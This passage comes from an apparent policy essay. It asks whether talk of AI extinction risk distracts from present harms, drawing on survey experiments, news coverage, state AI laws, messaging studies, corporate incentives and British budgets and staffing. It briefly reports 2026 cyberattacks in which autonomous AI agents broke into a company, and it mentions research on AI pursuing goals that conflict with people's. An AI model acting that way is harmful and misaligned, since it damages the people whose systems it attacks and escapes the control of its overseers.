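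In the first experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various effects. Hoes and Gilardi suspected that this combined two questions, so in the second they asked separately how likely each effect was within ten years and how much it would matter if it happened. In the third they asked all three questions. The next table shows how the extinction headlines changed ratings of present harms relative to the control group.

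| Experiment | Participants | Question about present harms | Change in rating | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| May 2024 | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| May 2024 | The same | Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | Capability (1 to 5) | +0.12 | 0.22 |
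| June 2024 | The same | Capability (1 to 10) | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| June 2024 | The same | Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| June 2024 | The same | Impact (1 to 10) | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so about three would have fallen below 0.05 by chance even if none were true. The adjusted figures allow for this.

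The headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June on a five-point scale. Concern about present harms mostly rose slightly or did not change. The exception was in May, when people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Perhaps harms such as algorithmic bias seem smaller when compared with extinction.

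The June experiment did not show the same fall, although it had more participants and each of them answered questions about every harm. But it included no one from Britain, where half the May participants lived, so it doesn't rule out the effect there. Hoes and Gilardi report no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a fair reading and a weaker claim than their title makes. Participants generally thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes, and more likely to cause them.

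Participants could also rate both extinction and bias nine out of ten, whereas newspapers have limited front-page space and committees hold a limited number of hearings. They answered after reading five headlines, so the experiments can't show what years of such coverage do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, likewise treats the result as evidence about individuals that leaves open what happens to agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas have made documented harms less visible.

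### News coverage and searches

Existential risk gets a small share of news coverage of AI harms, so it probably does not crowd out present harms. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, analysed 16,312 English-language articles about harm from AI published by outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Half of the articles (50.6%) covered societal risks such as lost jobs and political deception, and a third (32.9%) covered legal matters such as privacy and discrimination. Only 7.24% covered existential risk. African outlets gave it the smallest share of their coverage, and European and Middle Eastern outlets the largest, at about 9%.

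About 1,200 articles were on existential risk and more than 8,000 were on societal risks. Even if each of the 1,200 had replaced an article on societal risks, there would have been only about 14% more articles on societal risks without them. But the count gives equal weight to front-page articles and those further back, which get less attention. Allaham and colleagues also couldn't retrieve most of the articles they wanted, often because of paywalls. They sorted the articles with a language model whose labels often differed from those of human readers, so they reported only the six categories it was best at finding.

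Changes over time are a better test. In spring 2023, a statement on extinction risk signed by the heads of the main AI companies made headlines. At the end of that year, a writer who works in AI governance, and is closer to the people worried about catastrophe, compared Google searches from before and after that spring. Searches for most critics of present AI harms, and for the organisations they work in, held steady or rose.

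The writer then tried to separate interest in existential risk from general interest in AI. A rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk went with a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Most of the other estimates were close to zero. The writer admits that this evidence is weak, because the method assumes that only general interest in AI affects both kinds of search.

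The same analysis covered charitable grants. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $0.57 million over five years. In August 2023 it gave the league $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. But foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may have been made before talk of extinction became widespread. We also can't know how much the foundations would have given without that talk.

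### What legislators work on

In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order on AI that dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous models. Narayanan cites it as a case where campaigners on present harms and campaigners on future risks benefited from each other's efforts, though they mostly refused to work together. The Bletchley summit a few days later supports the view that concern for one kind of risk takes attention from the other, since three of its four roundtables on risk were about catastrophic risks and one was about democracy, rights and fairness. The British organisers said other international bodies were better placed to deal with present harms.

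The numbers are larger in American state legislatures. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, from the bill-tracking firm MultiState, gives fewer than 200 AI bills in 2023, more than 600 in 2024 and 1,200 in 2025. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from Engine, a group that lobbies for start-ups, puts the 2026 figure above 1,500. The two groups may count differently, but the total has clearly grown several times over since the extinction statement, so there was room for more bills on both kinds of risk.

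Most of the growth in state AI legislation went to present harms. States had enacted 109 AI laws in 2026 by 1 July, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026). Fourteen of these concerned companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner, and they passed in both Republican-run and Democratic-run states. Laws on the most advanced models are much rarer, though California and New York passed theirs in 2025. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* lists six other states with bills on catastrophic risks in 2026, but by July only Illinois had got one through its legislature.

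People worried about one present harm, algorithmic discrimination, did lose badly. Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad rules against it. Colorado replaced its 2024 law with a much weaker one before the original took effect. Engine attributes the change to legal and political pressure, including a lawsuit that the federal Justice Department joined. Brennen adds that a December 2025 order from President Trump may have steered states towards regulating chatbots, because it threatened to challenge state AI laws but exempted those on child safety. The administration also opposed state laws on frontier models, so its hostility to regulation explains the collapse better than competition from concern about superintelligence does.

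Some state AI committees have instead neglected future risks. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) compared the reports of all 18 state AI committees that had published one with research papers on AI risk. None of the reports discussed AI pursuing goals of its own that conflict with people's, a risk that 48% of the papers mentioned. Half of the reports covered AI working less well for some groups of people, compared with 17% of the papers. One of the reports' most common recommendations was AI literacy for pupils, workers and the public. This doesn't prove that readiness crowded out the more extreme risks, because the committees may have found those risks implausible.

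Attention in Congress is harder to measure, because a single hearing can cover several subjects. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses six hearings on AI oversight, with 21 witnesses, that a Senate panel held between 2023 and 2024. Two were entirely about present concerns, namely the future of journalism and election deepfakes. In June 2025 a congressman showed a House hearing a clip from *The Matrix* to illustrate what artificial general intelligence might do, according to the transcript (U.S. Congress, 2025).

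The attacks of 2026 then pushed loss of control up the agenda. In September, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reported that lawmakers in both parties were proposing new policies in response. By then the worry was partly about present harm, since the agents had already broken into a company. At a roundtable described on the website of the Office of Rep. Min, members also raised leaks of government data, sexual deepfakes and the energy AI uses, so one meeting could cover both kinds of risk. This doesn't show how the members' staff divided their time afterwards.

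### Which warnings move people

Some campaigners against AI catastrophe now prefer to talk about other issues. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to sign a petition or contact their representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling.

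Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst overall. This does not contradict Hoes and Gilardi, whose participants could worry about every risk without having to choose between them.

Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and Blue State, want governments to reduce severe risks. They plan to mobilise people over jobs and children and use that pressure to get rules that also cover catastrophic risks. If this works, concern about present harms would help the work on future ones. But voters who are angry about chatbots and children may get a law on only that issue, which is mostly what the states passed in 2026.

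Surveys of the public may also miss crowding out. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that over the past decade wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. The spending produced trained people who went to work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government, even though Seismic found that the public still ranked the risk lowest. If an official writes rules on frontier models instead of rules on hiring software, a survey of newspaper readers will not detect the change.

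### Who gains from each kind of talk

Some people still suspect that AI companies benefit from talk of superintelligence, despite the evidence on readers. In October 2026 a contributor to ITWeb, a South African technology news site, argued that firms promising extraordinary machines can present themselves as indispensable advisers on how to govern them. Regulators might then serve the industry and neglect insecure products, surveillance and the electricity and water that data centres use. The writer adds that AI's dangers, like its benefits before them, have become "another reason to ask for more money". The writer still thinks future risks deserve investigation, but wants workers, affected communities and independent researchers to help set priorities.

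The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for national safety rules based on requirements it says it already meets, while a political fund financed by its president was spending to oppose state regulation. A company gains from rules that cost it nothing and might burden its competitors.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds most steps in the distraction argument poorly supported. In one version, talk of extinction attracts investment, which distracts people from present harms. Investment did rise, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear of extinction. Even if the talk had caused the investment, more money for AI companies needn't stop anyone from regulating hiring software. Executives could distract people by using their prominence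 to argue for self-regulation, but companies also show strong concern about present harms, which damage their brands.

Talk of superintelligence can also backfire on AI companies. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders quoted AI leaders' fears about losing control when he announced a bill in September 2026 to ban superintelligence permanently. The bill has done the companies little harm so far, and it may never pass.

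The same suspicion applies to readiness. Pupils who learn to write with one company's chatbot are likely future customers. Google took part in the Sierra Leone trial that tested its own product. In 2025 Microsoft promised more than $4 billion over five years in cash, AI tools and cloud services for schools, colleges and charities. That year the British government enlisted Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others to help train 7.5 million workers. Companies also had a large say in the American state committees. Migineishvili and colleagues found that 19 of the 35 outsiders who informed New Jersey's committee came from industry, and only three from civic groups. The committee warned in its report that the longer the state took to expand its use of AI, "the harder it will become".

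Companies can profit from either agenda, so their motives are a poor reason for choosing between the two. Those motives matter more for the details of each agenda. A ministry could pay for courses that teach people to check any chatbot's answers, not just to use one supplier's, and for testers whose access to a model doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill, since companies have less to gain from either.

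### How the budgets compare

Britain publishes enough figures for a rough comparison. TechFirst, its £187 million programme for digital and AI learning, has four parts, and the school part is one of the smallest.

| British spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year |
| TechFirst, all four parts | £187 million over several years |
| TechFirst, for secondary schools | £24 million over three years |
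| TechFirst, for undergraduates and doctoral students | About £145 million |
| Core schools budget for England | More than £60 billion a year |

Spread over three years, TechFirst would cost about £62 million a year, close to the institute's budget, so a minister could roughly double one by closing the other. But the institute's budget is very small compared with spending on schools. Divided among England's nine million or so pupils, it would give schools about £7 a pupil.

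It's hard to find a case in which a government cut one of these budgets to fund the other. When the new Labour government cancelled £1.3 billion of promised computing projects in August 2024, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh, it said its predecessor had never allocated money for them. The government kept the AI safety institute, but the institute's budget was far too small to have saved the projects. In 2025 the government announced the TechFirst skills programme while continuing to fund the institute.

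The United States comes closer to a trade-off. In 2024 Congress funded a federal AI institute while cutting its parent agency's total budget by about a tenth. The institute's funding probably took money from other work on standards, though it was less than 1% of the agency's budget.

Security has also displaced other AI work in Britain. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wrote to the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, asking it to concentrate on defence and saying the government could review its longer-term funding. The AI Security Institute had dropped bias from its work months earlier, so people who work on present harms had good reason to feel pushed aside. But ministers gave national security as the reason in both cases, and they could have made the same choices without believing in superintelligence.

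The United Nations has hardly any money for AI readiness that work on future risks could take away. At the Delhi summit in February 2026, Guterres said he was aiming for $3 billion for a global fund to build AI capacity, and in Geneva five months later he was still promising a proposal. If Britain closed its AI Security Institute and donated a full year's budget, it would cover about 3% of that target. Guterres put the target at less than 1% of one technology firm's annual revenue. Poor countries lack capacity mainly because rich governments and companies haven't paid for it, and ending work on catastrophic risks would free up very little money.

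### The people both sides need

Skilled staff are harder to find than money. In a National Audit Office survey, 70% of British government bodies said a lack of skills was a barrier to using AI. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in 2025 that about half of the posts in the civil service's digital and data recruitment campaigns went unfilled in 2024.

Most AI readiness work doesn't draw on the same people as work on future risks. Teaching an AI literacy course takes different skills from testing whether a model will help build a weapon, and a tester would rarely apply for a teaching job that starts at about £33,000. The two do compete for engineers who could audit a benefits system or a medical tool, because those engineers could also test frontier AI. The AI Security Institute has advertised technical posts at up to £145,000, more than most regulators can pay.

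How many staff the institute takes from regulators depends on where its hires would otherwise have worked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it hires 15 testers in a year. If all 15 would have gone to the regulators for medicines, data protection and finance, those regulators lose 15 people. If 12 would have stayed at AI companies and the other three would have gone to the regulators, the regulators lose three people and the state gains 12. Many of the institute's staff came from companies and universities, so the regulators probably lose far fewer people than it hires.

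A country with only a dozen qualified testers is less able to address both kinds of risk at once. A tester who spends a month on a frontier model can't spend it checking a hospital's diagnostic software. Extra money won't change that quickly, because a student who starts a doctorate in 2026 will probably not finish until about 2030. Britain's largest investment in AI skills, the £145 million for undergraduates and doctoral students, could therefore help with both, but not for several years.
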